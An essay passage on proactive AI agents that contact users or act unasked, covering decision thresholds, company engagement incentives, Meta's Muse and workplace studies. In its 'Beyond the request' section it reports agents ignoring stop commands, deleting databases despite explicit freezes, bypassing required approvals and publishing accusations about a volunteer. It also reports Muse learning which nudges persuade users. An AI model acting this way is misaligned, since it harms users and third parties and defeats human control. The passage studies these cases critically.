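Neither Ruth nor her agent can tell whether the cost of an unwanted draft is 0.3 or 0.9. The costs are of different kinds, such as lost minutes, irritation and embarrassment, and it isn't obvious how to add them up. They also vary between people and through the day. A critic can fairly object that the formula makes invented numbers look precise, and that λ has the same problem.

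Horvitz replies in his paper that designers and users can choose a threshold without calculating expected utilities, as LookOut allowed its users to do, but that their choice still implies "a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model". The formula can be worked backwards from the threshold. Anyone who sets p* at 0.33 is treating an unwanted action as half as bad as a wanted one is good, whether or not they have thought about it, and a p* of 0.90 raises that ratio to nine times as bad.

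A system can have an implicit threshold for acting even if its makers never mention one. PEARL, the game assistant whose interruptions annoyed players in *Oops, Not Now*, responded to every distinct link a player created on the board, with no minimum pause between comments. Its threshold was in effect zero, which makes sense only if unwanted comments do no harm. At least five of the ten players minimised or abandoned it.

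The main score in Xie and colleagues' benchmark is a less obvious example. It averages two rates: the share of moments needing help at which a model helps correctly, and the share of other moments at which it stays silent. Because only 41.9 per cent of the moments in the test need help, missing one of them lowers the score as much as about 1.4 false alarms. A model whose help is always good therefore gets the best score by speaking whenever it estimates the chance that help is needed at above about 42 per cent.

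That threshold depends on the share of moments in the test that called for help, not on how much people mind being interrupted. If only one moment in 20 called for help, the same scoring method would set the threshold at 5 per cent and allow a model 19 false alarms for each useful intervention, a rate few people would choose for their phones.

A developer who declines to estimate B and C ends up assuming values for them anyway. The developer may not know the right values, but rough estimates are often enough. Only the ratio of C to B affects the threshold p*, so an agent could ask its user how many useless messages they would accept for one useful one. If B is 0.6 and C is between 0.2 and 0.5, p* is between 0.25 and 0.45. At any threshold in that range, an agent that is 90 per cent sure can act and one that is 5 per cent sure can stay silent.

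Letting users set how often the agent acts without being asked also helps, though less than it might seem. Some users will set it too low because they rarely learn of the help they missed. Those who never change the setting keep the developer's default.

A harder problem is that costs build up. The tenth message of the day may bother Ruth more than the first, and no single message causes her growing feeling that the calendar is no longer her own. An agent that weighs each initiative separately could approve every one and still leave her worse off after a month. Tang and colleagues address this with budgets that cap the total cost of interruptions, questions and lost privacy over time, but somebody has to choose their size.

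Horvitz meant B to be the user's gain, but the formula works with anyone's. If a company uses its own gain from Ruth reopening the app, the formula will justify sending her messages she would rather not receive.

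## The case that unrequested contact serves the company's engagement figures

Critics of Meta and its rivals suspect that the companies consider their own gain as well as the user's, and that much unrequested contact happens because it brings people back to a product. The argument is older than AI agents, and people who make it often trace it to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon.

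In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Simon observed that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden therefore falls on the recipient, and the sender can easily overlook it. Simon also argued that a computer system relieves an organisation's staff, rather than adding to their load, only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent that reads a hundred emails and gives Ruth a three-line summary would meet this standard, provided she no longer has to read the emails, but one that reads them and adds six suggestions of its own would not.

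Until 2009, an iPhone app had no way of its own to reach someone who had closed it. Apple then let app makers send push notifications, which appear on the phone whether or not the app is open. These suited news that people were waiting for, such as a message from a friend. But notifications could also bring back people who had lost interest, and companies began sending them for things nobody was waiting for, such as a post by someone the user barely knew. Sending a notification costs a company almost nothing, so most of the burden falls on the recipient, which is consistent with Simon's argument.

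Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how Instagram ranked possible notifications heavily by past engagement, which the company concedes could make them feel repetitive. Someone who liked both short videos and friends' stories, but had recently opened more stories, would be notified only about stories. Meta responded by balancing predicted engagement against variety. That may well make the notifications less tedious, but predicted engagement still doesn't measure whether someone wants to be interrupted.

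Critics think advertising makes this worse. In 2019 Rohit Chopra, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, dissented from the agency's order on Facebook. In a passage that EPIC's *Social Media Privacy* quotes, Chopra argued that Facebook had a strong incentive to increase the time people spent on it and to "curate an environment that goads users into monetizable actions". (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an American campaign group.)

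### How a company's gain lowers the threshold

The action threshold from the previous section can show how large this conflict of interest might be. The numbers here are only an illustration. As before, a wanted contact gains the user B = 0.6 and an unwanted one costs them C = 0.3. Now suppose the company gains r = 0.2 from every contact, wanted or not, perhaps because the user reopens the app and sees an advertisement. If the company cares about the user's welfare exactly as much as its own gain, it will make contact when

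p × B − (1 − p) × C + r > 0

which gives a threshold of

(C − r) / (B + C)

The company's threshold is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, whereas the user's is 0.33. A contact with a probability between the two does the user more harm than good on average.

Suppose a company sends 100 messages, each with a 20 per cent chance of being welcome. The 20 welcome messages benefit their recipients by 12 in total and the other 80 do 24 in harm, leaving users worse off by 12. The company gains 20, which is more than its users lose, so it can send all 100 even if it sincerely counts all the harm to them.

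That assumption is generous. If the company gives its users' welfare half the weight of its own gain, the threshold falls below zero, and the company should contact everyone all the time. The threshold also falls below zero at full weight if r exceeds 0.3.

This can happen without anyone intending to exploit users. If a product team tries two rules for sending messages and keeps whichever produces more weekly users, it has given r a positive value, even if nobody wrote that value down. The critique also doesn't apply to many messages. A user should want a message that has a 70 per cent chance of being welcome, whether or not the company profits from it. For example, a warning about a missed flight is just as useful if it also improves the company's retention figures.

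### Chatbots that write first

Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, were early to send unprompted messages. Replika, for example, can write to users who haven't written to it. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to do something similar. People had made these chatbots in AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots with their own personalities.

According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, Meta told Business Insider that a chatbot would follow up only if the user had started the conversation, and wouldn't try again if the user ignored the first follow-up. The chatbot was also supposed to keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive subjects that the user hadn't raised. Particle News' *Meta tests proactive follow up messages in AI Studio chatbots*, a summary of the reporting, adds that the user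 must have sent at least five messages and that the follow-up had to come within 14 days. It says the trial was meant to boost re-engagement and retention, while Meta was pursuing $2 billion to $3 billion in generative AI revenue that year.

The limits are fairly strict, since someone who doesn't want to hear from a chatbot gets one message and can prevent more by ignoring it. But the conditions all concern the user's past use of the product. A person who sent five messages last week probably enjoyed the conversation, but that is weak evidence that they want to resume it when the chatbot writes. Unlike a dot that reports a refund, a chatbot character may have nothing to report, so it is harder to see what the user would lose if it stayed silent.

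On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise advertising and content. Under such a policy, a reply to an unprompted message can be useful to the company even if the user sees no advertisement that day, because it may reveal what they would like to buy. EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) reports that a coalition of 36 advocates for privacy, consumers, children and civil rights asked the FTC to stop the plan.

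### What Meta gains from Muse

Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent doesn't share conversations, or the data on the user's dedicated cloud computer, with the company's advertising systems. Axios reports that Muse also carries no advertising. The claim that Muse is simply Facebook's business model in a new app therefore needs further argument.

Meta presents unprompted suggestions as a benefit. Its launch post describes how Muse can turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party and remember what each guest can't eat. Meta constantly updates the app's feed of ideas, apparently based on what users discuss with Muse and which services they connect (Siegler, *Meta's Amusing Muse*, 2026). The feed has its own tab, so it doesn't interrupt users who leave it closed.

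How Meta will make money from Muse is less clear. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to generate more revenue per user than the company's apps, according to Bell's (2026) *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. But TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Meta expects most people to stay on the free plan. The paid plans are $20 and $100 a month.

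By a rough calculation, that goal would be hard to reach with subscriptions alone. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta took in $64.60 billion from July to September and that its apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users. That is about $6 a month for each daily user. To match it, about three in ten Muse users would have to take the $20 plan, and more than that in the United States, where Meta earns well above its global average. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable share for an app whose free version does most of what people need.

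The other likely source of revenue is shopping. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce opportunities. If Meta takes a cut of each purchase, its incentive would differ from the one that critics of social media usually describe. Meta earns more the longer people scroll, but it would earn its cut of a concert ticket even if the booking took a few seconds. Muse could leave its users with more free time than Instagram does, and Meta would still have a reason to make it suggest too many concerts. The second half of Chopra's complaint, about goading people into monetizable actions, would then fit better than the first.

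Unrequested contact can also bring in data. Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026) summarizes a September test by WIRED, which found that Muse repeatedly pushed users to connect their email, bank accounts and documents. Each connection makes the agent more useful, which is a fair reason to ask once. Asking again after a refusal is harder to defend, particularly since Meta trains its models on interactions unless the user opts out. Critics quoted in the summary also warned that Muse could still shape advertising indirectly. The summary doesn't explain how, but people who take a suggestion from Muse may then search or shop on Meta's other apps, where its advertising systems do operate.

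EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* objects to the word "agent". Calli Schroeder, the lawyer who wrote it, says the term may lead people to believe the software has a duty to act in their best interest, which Schroeder considers far from today's reality. The objection also applies to Simo's comparison with the assistants of the wealthy. Those assistants usually work for the person who pays them, but people on Muse's free plan pay Meta nothing, so it will have to earn its money some other way.

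Meta replies that each person stays in control of their Muse. Users choose which services it can reach and whether it may send email or only read it, and they can inspect a record of what it has done and plans to do. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes a video in which Zuckerberg says the company designed Muse "from the ground up for privacy and security". These are real protections, but they mostly address privacy and security, and a user could have perfect privacy and still get too many messages. TechRepublic mentions a more relevant control, a setting for how proactive Muse should be.

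### How an agent differs from a notification

An ordinary notification usually needs an event. If Ruth hasn't opened a social network for four days, the company has to wait for somebody to post something or dig up a post she missed. Her agent can find a true and personal reason to write in her grant application deadline, a colleague's unanswered question or a half-planned holiday. Ruth can't easily tell whether the agent wrote because of the deadline or because she had been away for four days.

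The agent can also learn which reasons for contact get a user to respond. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (TIME, 2026) reports on the internal instructions that Meta gives Muse, which users can read through the app's file browser. Every hour, the agent updates its notes on the user and on people mentioned in their chats and emails, including people who have never used Muse. It infers goals that the user has "not said out loud", and every night it analyses the day's conversations. It also identifies which kinds of prompts get the best response, and the instructions include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

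That sentence has at least two readings. The user may be busy all day and glad to handle small jobs at night, in which case Muse is being considerate. Or they may be tired by ten and agree to things they would have turned down at noon. Their response rate would be higher either way, so Muse can't tell from the rate alone which is true.

What an agent learns from one user may be used on others. According to the instructions, Muse agents teach each other through shared lessons, with names and other identifying details removed. TIME's example is a lesson about when nudges are most persuasive. A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute the findings, but told TIME that the company uses the de-identified lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly between users' machines. That difference matters more for privacy than for persuasion, because a technique that works on thousands of people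 can be useful on the next person without anyone's name attached.

The instructions also tell Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with its user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. Most people would find a dull message harder to ignore from something that remembers their jokes than from a stranger. Still, nothing TIME quotes tells Muse to maximise visits or time spent, and a company trying to build a good assistant would also want it to learn when people like to hear from it. The instructions show that Muse could do what critics fear, but they don't establish the company's motive.

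The timing of messages would be better evidence. An agent that serves its user should send messages in response to events in the user's life, such as a bill going up or a meeting moving. One designed to improve the company's retention should write more when the user starts using it less, even in a week when nothing has happened. Meta could check this from its own records.

Both the company that makes a proactive agent and outside service providers have something to gain from it. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in tests with simulated users that outside providers can also steer the agent towards what they are selling.

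### Where the motive is weaker

Defenders of the companies can reasonably reply that an agent that pesters people will drive them away, that every message takes computing power, and that a subscriber pays the same fee however often the agent writes. Each of these points can be added to the illustration, but none settles the matter alone.

If the company loses 100 times as much when a user leaves as it gains from one contact, each unwanted message would need about a 1.5 per cent chance of driving its recipient away for the company's threshold to return to 0.33. Someone who got two unwanted messages a day would then last about a month on average. People who are furious may well leave that fast. Those who find the messages mildly draining probably won't, especially once the agent knows their friends' diets and has access to their calendar, because they would lose its help as well. Reducing the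 number of messages is much easier than leaving, and a clear setting for this would protect more people than the threat of departure does.

For now, computing costs also discourage a company from making unrequested contact. If a contact costs the company 0.1 to produce, its threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.22, and at 0.2 the cost cancels out the gain. But Zuckerberg plans to make Muse's use of computing power ten times more efficient within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on Meta's October call with investors. That would cut a cost of 0.1 to 0.01 and lower the threshold to 0.12. Much of the expense probably comes from reading the inbox and looking for ways to help. Once an agent has done that, sending a message adds almost no cost, and the company may want a return on what it has already spent.

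Subscription pricing does the most to weaken a company's motive for unrequested contact. OpenAI sells dots only on paid plans, and a dot that sends fifty messages a month earns no more in fees than one that sends five. Some of the work that pleases users also brings the company no obvious revenue. ABC News mentions people whose Muse found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions or negotiated a lower internet bill. An agent built purely to encourage spending would probably do neither.

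The reply is therefore strongest for a paid agent whose maker takes no share of purchases, when the agent is expensive to run and users can easily turn it down. It is weaker for an agent that is free to use and makes money from purchases, and weaker still if the company needs good usage figures for other reasons. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga reports. Investors will presumably want to know how many still use it.

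Even a company that sells its agent by subscription has a reason to remind users what they are paying for, because subscriptions have to be renewed. The company might profit for a while from people who forget they are paying, as gyms do from members who never come, but many of them will eventually notice the charge, perhaps because another agent points it out. The reason to contact subscribers is strongest for those who hardly use the agent, even though they have given the least sign of wanting to hear from it.

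## The case for permission before initiative

An agent could serve its user faithfully, act at a convenient time and still do things it had no right to do. Imagine that Ruth's agent waits until she is free at lunch, then emails her colleague that she can't meet on Thursday at three because of a medical appointment but could meet at two. The colleague agrees. The agent hasn't interrupted Ruth, and the meeting is at the time she would have picked. She could still object that she hadn't decided to answer and that her appointment was nobody else's business.

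People who hold the permission view think a user is right to object when an agent sends an email she hadn't authorised, even if the result is good. Even when its help is useful, an agent that acts without permission may make a choice that belonged to the user, disclose her affairs, or create work for people who never agreed to be involved.

Waiting can fix bad timing, but it would not have given the agent the right to tell her colleague about her health.

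A defender of Horvitz's rule can reply that the formula already covers this. Lost privacy and lost control are costs, so a designer can add them to C, and the agent will then need to be surer before it sends anything. The two views will often recommend the same behaviour, but they differ when the agent is very confident. With the threshold of 90 per cent for sending an email in Ruth's name, Horvitz's rule lets an agent that is 95 per cent sure send it. On the permission view, being 95 per cent sure that Ruth would agree is a good reason to ask her, but the agent can't send the email until she does agree.

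The permission view is hard to hold without exceptions. If a thief is emptying Ruth's bank account at three in the morning and she doesn't answer her phone, most people would want the agent to freeze her card, even if she had never authorised it. Doctors treat unconscious patients on similar grounds. But this exception applies only when the person can't be reached and delay would do serious harm, and very little of what an agent finds in an inbox meets both conditions.

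### Team Agent joins the office

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how people react to an agent with this much freedom. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, they studied Team Agent, a proactive agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company. They don't name the company, but they and the agent's developers work at Google. Over five months, the agent and its users produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent.

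Team Agent had its own account and took part in group chats like a colleague. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings, comment on documents and send people private messages about how they were talking to each other, all without being asked.

The developers had thought about permission. Team members signed a consent agreement before the agent joined, an administrator chose which folders it could read, and teams could list the people it could message privately. Anyone could hide a message or document from the agent by tagging it #NoAgent.

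In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When somebody asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. The agent had permission to open the file, but nobody had given it permission to share it.

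On another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, as if fixing them were part of the vice-president's job. The participant from that team was fairly relaxed about the agent's failings. The team had given it a name, and the participant put its problems down to a learning curve. But the study doesn't record what the vice-president thought, because the interviewees were all engineers, research scientists, and program or product managers.

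In a third case, the agent mistook a lively discussion, in which people were adding points of view, for a disagreement and offered to arrange a meeting that nobody wanted. Another participant said such an offer is worse than an ordinary useless message because it creates a "social obligation", since someone now has to turn down a meeting with a colleague. Declining might cause offense in a way that dismissing a notification can't.

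These cases are weaker evidence for the permission view than they first appear. An agent that understood the company better would have left the vice-president alone, and one that could tell a debate from a quarrel wouldn't have offered the meeting. Even the poster's owner had hinted that it wasn't ready. One participant asked whether it would be fine for agents to interrupt if they always had the right answer, and for some of these complaints it may be.

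A better agent would do less to address the complaints about being watched, because it would read the chat just as closely. Several participants were shocked when the agent privately criticised people's tone, in one case over a sarcastic joke that a better agent would have understood. One began to feel that they had to be positive all the time, and another compared the agent to Big Brother. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent couldn't see.

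The consent arrangements also fell short. One participant complained that they couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages, even though the agent could send them only to people on the team's list. Qadri and colleagues point out that this safeguard depends on how an administrator sets it up and explains it. In a team, one person's choice of settings can be treated as everyone's permission.

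### The users who valued it

Someone can evidently find an agent indispensable and still resent some of what it does without being asked. The participant who called Team Agent a "lifesaver" also described a morning when developers arrived to find their documents full of its comments, which took them away from their work. The agent tended to treat differences between versions of a document as contradictions.

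Others praised the behaviour that annoyed their colleagues. One was glad when the agent suggested turning a long chat exchange into a meeting, and when it messaged them privately because their work had drifted from the team's plan. Another thought it had behaved very nicely in asking two people who were dominating a channel of 1,500 members to move their conversation elsewhere. Some wanted it to be pushier, since a good program manager tells people when they are wrong.

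The agent also found a software fault by a route that one participant thought no human would have tried. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to wait for permission, because people can't easily authorise a search they would never have thought of. They could give the agent general permission to look for faults, but the same participant also complained that the agent had cluttered documents with mistaken diagnoses.

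These findings don't show how common each reaction was. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, all at one company where employees like to experiment with AI. They also relied on what people told them. For instance, one participant suspected that their team was using its chat less since the agent arrived, but nobody measured chat use.

Some of the paper's 16 authors built Team Agent, which is a conflict of interest. The researchers who ran the study did not help design the agent, and they controlled recruitment, analysis and framing. The developers saw only the final findings and anonymised quotations. Everyone worked for the same organisation, but the findings are unflattering enough to suggest that this separation helped reduce bias.

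### Earned agency

One participant felt that Team Agent had been "thrust upon us" and said it had asserted its space in the team without earning it. They might accept "earned agency", meaning that an agent starts with little freedom and gets more as it proves reliable. Another participant compared the agent to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. One team put this into practice by keeping the agent to low-stakes work in its own chat, where people could correct its mistakes.

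Qadri and colleagues recommend this approach, but their interviews also show why it may be slow. When a new employee does one job well, that is some evidence they will do the next one well. Team Agent could be very good at debugging and hopeless at social norms, which one participant said is unusual in humans. Filing a hundred bugs correctly is therefore little evidence that an agent should be allowed to message a vice-president, and it may have to earn each kind of freedom separately. Users also couldn't see what Team Agent had learned. One user told it to stop responding so much and it agreed, but the user had no idea what had changed in its memory.

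A classroom experiment gives some support to the idea that people will adjust their trust. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 student teams an AI teammate that decided when to speak, and followed the teams for five weeks. The students' ratings of its helpfulness depended more on what it did in each session than on how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

But those ratings may be a poor basis for granting power. Nine teams had an agent that challenged quick agreement, and eight had one that drew in quieter members. Students rated the second agent less helpful throughout, but when members rated how well their team worked together, the teams with that agent started below the others and finished above them. This is weak evidence, because the teamwork measure rests on three survey questions and only 48 students took part. Still, if teams had given an agent more freedom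 only when they found it helpful, they might have restricted the one that was doing them more good.

Saying that an agent has "earned" more authority can also be misleading. A good record, such as Ruth's twenty approved drafts, gives people a reason to grant that authority, but somebody still has to grant it.

### Help as a slight

Some people at the company disliked being managed by an agent, and one participant used the word "babysat". Their reaction resembles the self-threat that Harari and Amir measured in their 2025 experiments on imagined office work. In the first experiment, the helper was ChatGPT for some participants and a colleague called Taylor for others. All of them rated statements such as that the helper made them question their competence. A higher average score means more self-threat:

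| Helper | The participant asked for help | The help came unrequested |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help raised the score by 1.00 when it came from Taylor, the colleague, and by only 0.33 when it came from ChatGPT. These increases are about 0.8 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the effect for ChatGPT was small. Average willingness to accept the help fell from 6.24 to 5.46 for Taylor and from 5.43 to 4.91 for ChatGPT.

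Unrequested help was not significantly more or less threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor, the human colleague. The increase from requested to unrequested help was smaller for ChatGPT because asking it for help was already more threatening than asking Taylor. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that people mind unrequested help less when it comes from a machine. Harari and Amir suggest that the expectation of returning favours makes requested help easier to accept from a colleague, but not from software. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

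The second experiment counts somewhat against the permission view, because asking for permission on the spot didn't measurably reduce self-threat. The self-threat score was 2.47 when participants had asked an AI for help with their slides, 2.93 when the AI offered help and asked whether to proceed, and 2.84 when it said it had prepared a draft without being asked. Asking may not have helped because the offer itself implied that the person needed help. Permission granted well in advance might avoid this. Harari and Amir propose letting people choose how much initiative an AI may take, but they didn't test it.

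The effect probably depends on the task. Harari and Amir chose a client presentation because it displays people's competence, and few people take as much pride in claiming refunds. The wording may have mattered too, since a pop-up that opens with "Hey, let me help you with this" could irritate someone whatever it offered.

### Beyond the request

External actions can do more harm than a pop-up, because a purchase or a deleted file is harder to undo. When the journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought some. He hadn't told it not to, and its guess was wrong but not absurd, since people who look for cheap eggs often want eggs. However, Futurism reported that OpenAI had said at launch that Operator should ask for approval before "submitting an order", so the purchase also appears to have broken OpenAI's own stated limit.

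An agent that guesses wrong about what someone wants can improve by learning more about them, asking, or acting only when it is more confident. An agent that breaks a stated limit needs a different remedy, because the person has already said what they don't want, and learning more about their preferences would not help. In one of the failures that Wang and colleagues collected, a company founder had placed Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent deleted the company's live database, then reported that it had done so without permission.

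Broken limits are also a more serious problem for the permission view, because that view depends on agents doing only what people have authorised. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a chat is just another request for the agent to weigh against others. A firmer limit would make the forbidden action impossible, for example by not giving the agent the password.

But people often give an agent more access than they realise. A coding agent in Cursor was doing a routine job for a company called PocketOS when it used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion, and the agent wiped the company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it make a change without the required approval from two people. The change took a cloud service in mainland China offline for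 about 13 hours. In both cases the system allowed the action although nobody had meant to authorise it, much as Team Agent could open the poster.

Permission also gives users little protection if they can't withdraw it in time. An agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw began mass-deleting the emails of an alignment director at Meta. It ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down. In 60 of Wang and colleagues' cases, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those 60, the agent was working largely on its own.

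A user's permission doesn't settle what an agent may do to other people. Ruth can let her agent speak for her, but she can't consent for her colleague, or for a stranger who loses their place on a waitlist when an agent tests a booking system. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent had the task of contributing code to a software project. The volunteer who maintained the project rejected the agent's contribution because AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

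A reasonable standard is that an agent may do to others only what its user could decently do without asking them. Requiring consent from everyone an agent affects would be unworkable, since people don't ask each other's permission before sending an email. Emailing a colleague about a meeting meets the standard, but tagging a vice-president in 16 bugs probably doesn't, and publishing accusations about a volunteer certainly doesn't.

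### When asking becomes the interruption

The obvious objection to requiring permission is that every request interrupts the user. People made this complaint about Operator long before dots existed. Futurism's *Then what's the point?* recounts how a Bloomberg reporter got the agent to have ice cream delivered, but had to give it guidance and permission along the way. With enough such requests, it becomes easier to order the ice cream oneself.

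Permission requests from coding agents can add up quickly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Most took place inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely, but 720 went outside it and would each have needed the user's approval. At ten seconds each, those approvals would take two hours, not counting the time the user needs to get back to other work.

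People who face this many requests tend to stop reading them. Wang and colleagues warn that users can come to approve actions without reviewing them. Alpert (2025), an engineer, is unnerved to see others give coding agents unrestricted access to their computers, but usually approves each command and understands the temptation to approve everything at once. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to a mode that enforces no limits. An agent that asks too often may therefore leave its user less protected than one that asks rarely.

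OpenAI's answer for Codex is to have a second agent review the requests. In the same sample, it approved 713 of the 720. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases it refused, so only three reached the user. If people choose this arrangement knowing how it works, they have arguably given their permission in advance. But the reviewer's job is to catch dangerous actions, and a link to an unfinished poster isn't dangerous. The reviewer would need to know a lot about a person's relationships to catch that sort of mistake.

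Early accounts of dots show the appeal of an agent that needs as little attention as possible. The quick setup that pleased Ortiz is convenient, but someone who taps through it may not know what they have authorised. *ChatGPT Dots* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes a few days of testing a dot in a business. Hoeijmakers wants to hear about important things and would otherwise "quite happily be left alone", but also asks whose judgement is expressed when someone communicates through an assistant.

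An agent can satisfy both wishes if its job is narrow enough. Hoeijmakers is trying out a dot mainly to keep track of things, such as emails that need a reply and proposals awaiting a decision, not to produce more of them. Such an agent rarely needs approval, because it does little that affects anyone else. When an agent does act, asking for approval is most worthwhile if the action is hard to undo, discloses something or involves other people. The dot OpenAI describes asks before it requests a $300 refund, and few people would resent being asked.

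Standing permissions can remove the need for many requests for approval. Ruth could tell her agent once that it may rearrange meetings with her own team but must never mention her health, which would take her a minute and might spare her dozens of questions. She couldn't foresee everything, though. If her sister writes to ask whether Ruth is free on Thursday afternoon, the instruction about meetings doesn't apply, and even a plain "no" might prompt her sister to ask why. The agent would have to interrupt Ruth or leave the message for her to find.

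## What interruptions cost the person interrupted

Ruth's agent can ask her about her sister's message or leave it for her to find. Which it should do depends partly on how much time she loses when it interrupts her. If she loses a few seconds to an unwanted message, the builders are right that an agent can risk many false alarms to find one refund, but if she loses half an hour, the agent should normally stay silent.

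Suppose an agent sends Ruth eight messages a day that she doesn't want. A recent estimate is that a notification disrupts concentration for seven seconds, in which case she loses about a minute a day. Articles on productivity often quote 23 minutes, in which case she loses more than three hours. Research seems to support both figures, which are so far apart mainly because the researchers measured different things.

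### From the alert to the return

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, divide an interruption into phases. Someone whose phone buzzes halfway through a sentence may finish the sentence before looking. The office workers in the study often did something similar, completing paragraphs at many times their usual rate in the seconds before they switched to a new email.

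Ruth then turns to the message. What she was about to write is now a suspended goal, held only in her memory, and the message gives her other things to think about. She may also look at something else while holding her phone. When she goes back to the application, she has to find her place and work out what she meant to say next. Researchers call the delay before she resumes work the resumption lag. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) cites a theory that this delay comes from the effort of reactivating the suspended goal.

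Keeping interrupted work visible on the screen can help people return to it sooner. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took longer to return to a window when other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than when they could see most of it.

An interruption should be less disruptive at a task boundary, the moment between two units of work, because the person has less to remember. If the phone buzzes just after Ruth finishes writing a section, she has no half-formed sentence to forget. The psychologists Miyata and Norman suggested in 1986 that finishing a task briefly frees the mental resources a person had devoted to it.

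Considerate colleagues already wait for a good moment to interrupt. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris observed 24 office workers for *No Task Left Behind?* (2005) and found that people in neighbouring cubicles listened for signs that a teammate was free, such as the end of a phone call. Interruptions ended 63 per cent of these workers' stretches of work, against 49 per cent for people who sat apart from their teams. But the cubicle workers also spent longer on one thing before switching, averaging nearly 12 minutes instead of 10. Their teammates' timing may explain this, though the two groups could have differed in other ways.

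### What the experiments found

Bailey and Konstan tested the effect of the timing of interruptions on 50 people, who did short computer tasks such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. From time to time, a window covered the screen and asked them to choose a headline for a news story or decide what to do with some shares. The window opened midway through a task for half the participants and between tasks for the other half. Everyone did the same work, so only the timing differed.

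The following times are for the people whose window opened midway, and they leave out the time spent on the window itself:

| Task | Without an interruption | With an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 31.5 seconds | 39.1 seconds |
| Counting words | 15.3 seconds | 19.3 seconds |
| Reading a passage | 45.9 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Reading a tournament chart | 34.7 seconds | 38.3 seconds |
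| Ticking matching words | 16.2 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 seconds | 32.4 seconds |

The loss was largest for adding, where people had to keep a running total in their heads, and smallest for the form, where they could see which boxes were still empty. The window didn't slow people down when it opened between tasks. These losses come from comparing tasks within one group, although the paper's abstract presents them as a difference between the two groups. Bailey and Konstan found no significant difference in speed between the groups, probably because some people are much faster than others.

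The effect on people's feelings was clearer, and better timing removed much of the harm but not all of it. The average rating was 7.3 when the window opened between tasks and 11.4 when it opened midway through one, on a scale where 7 means "somewhat annoying" and 13 means "annoying". Anxiety, measured by a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, rose during the session by 6.3 points for people interrupted between tasks and 11.7 for those interrupted midway.

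People in the midway group also made twice as many errors, about two in every ten tasks instead of one. They made as many on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that expecting an interruption used some of their attention. They may also have been hurrying, since they seemed to finish the headlines and shares somewhat faster than the other group. In either case, an agent that might interrupt at any moment could harm Ruth's work even on a morning when it sends nothing.

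Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* that people can hide the harm of interruptions by working faster. They asked 48 people, mostly German students, to answer three batches of 12 emails while playing a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes.

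Participants spent 22.8 minutes on the emails when the supervisor left them alone and about 20.5 minutes when the supervisor kept asking questions. These times exclude the questions, so the interrupted participants may not have finished any earlier. Their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale when they were interrupted, and they also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. An employer could not have seen this harm from the emails, which were slightly shorter but just as polite and had no more errors.

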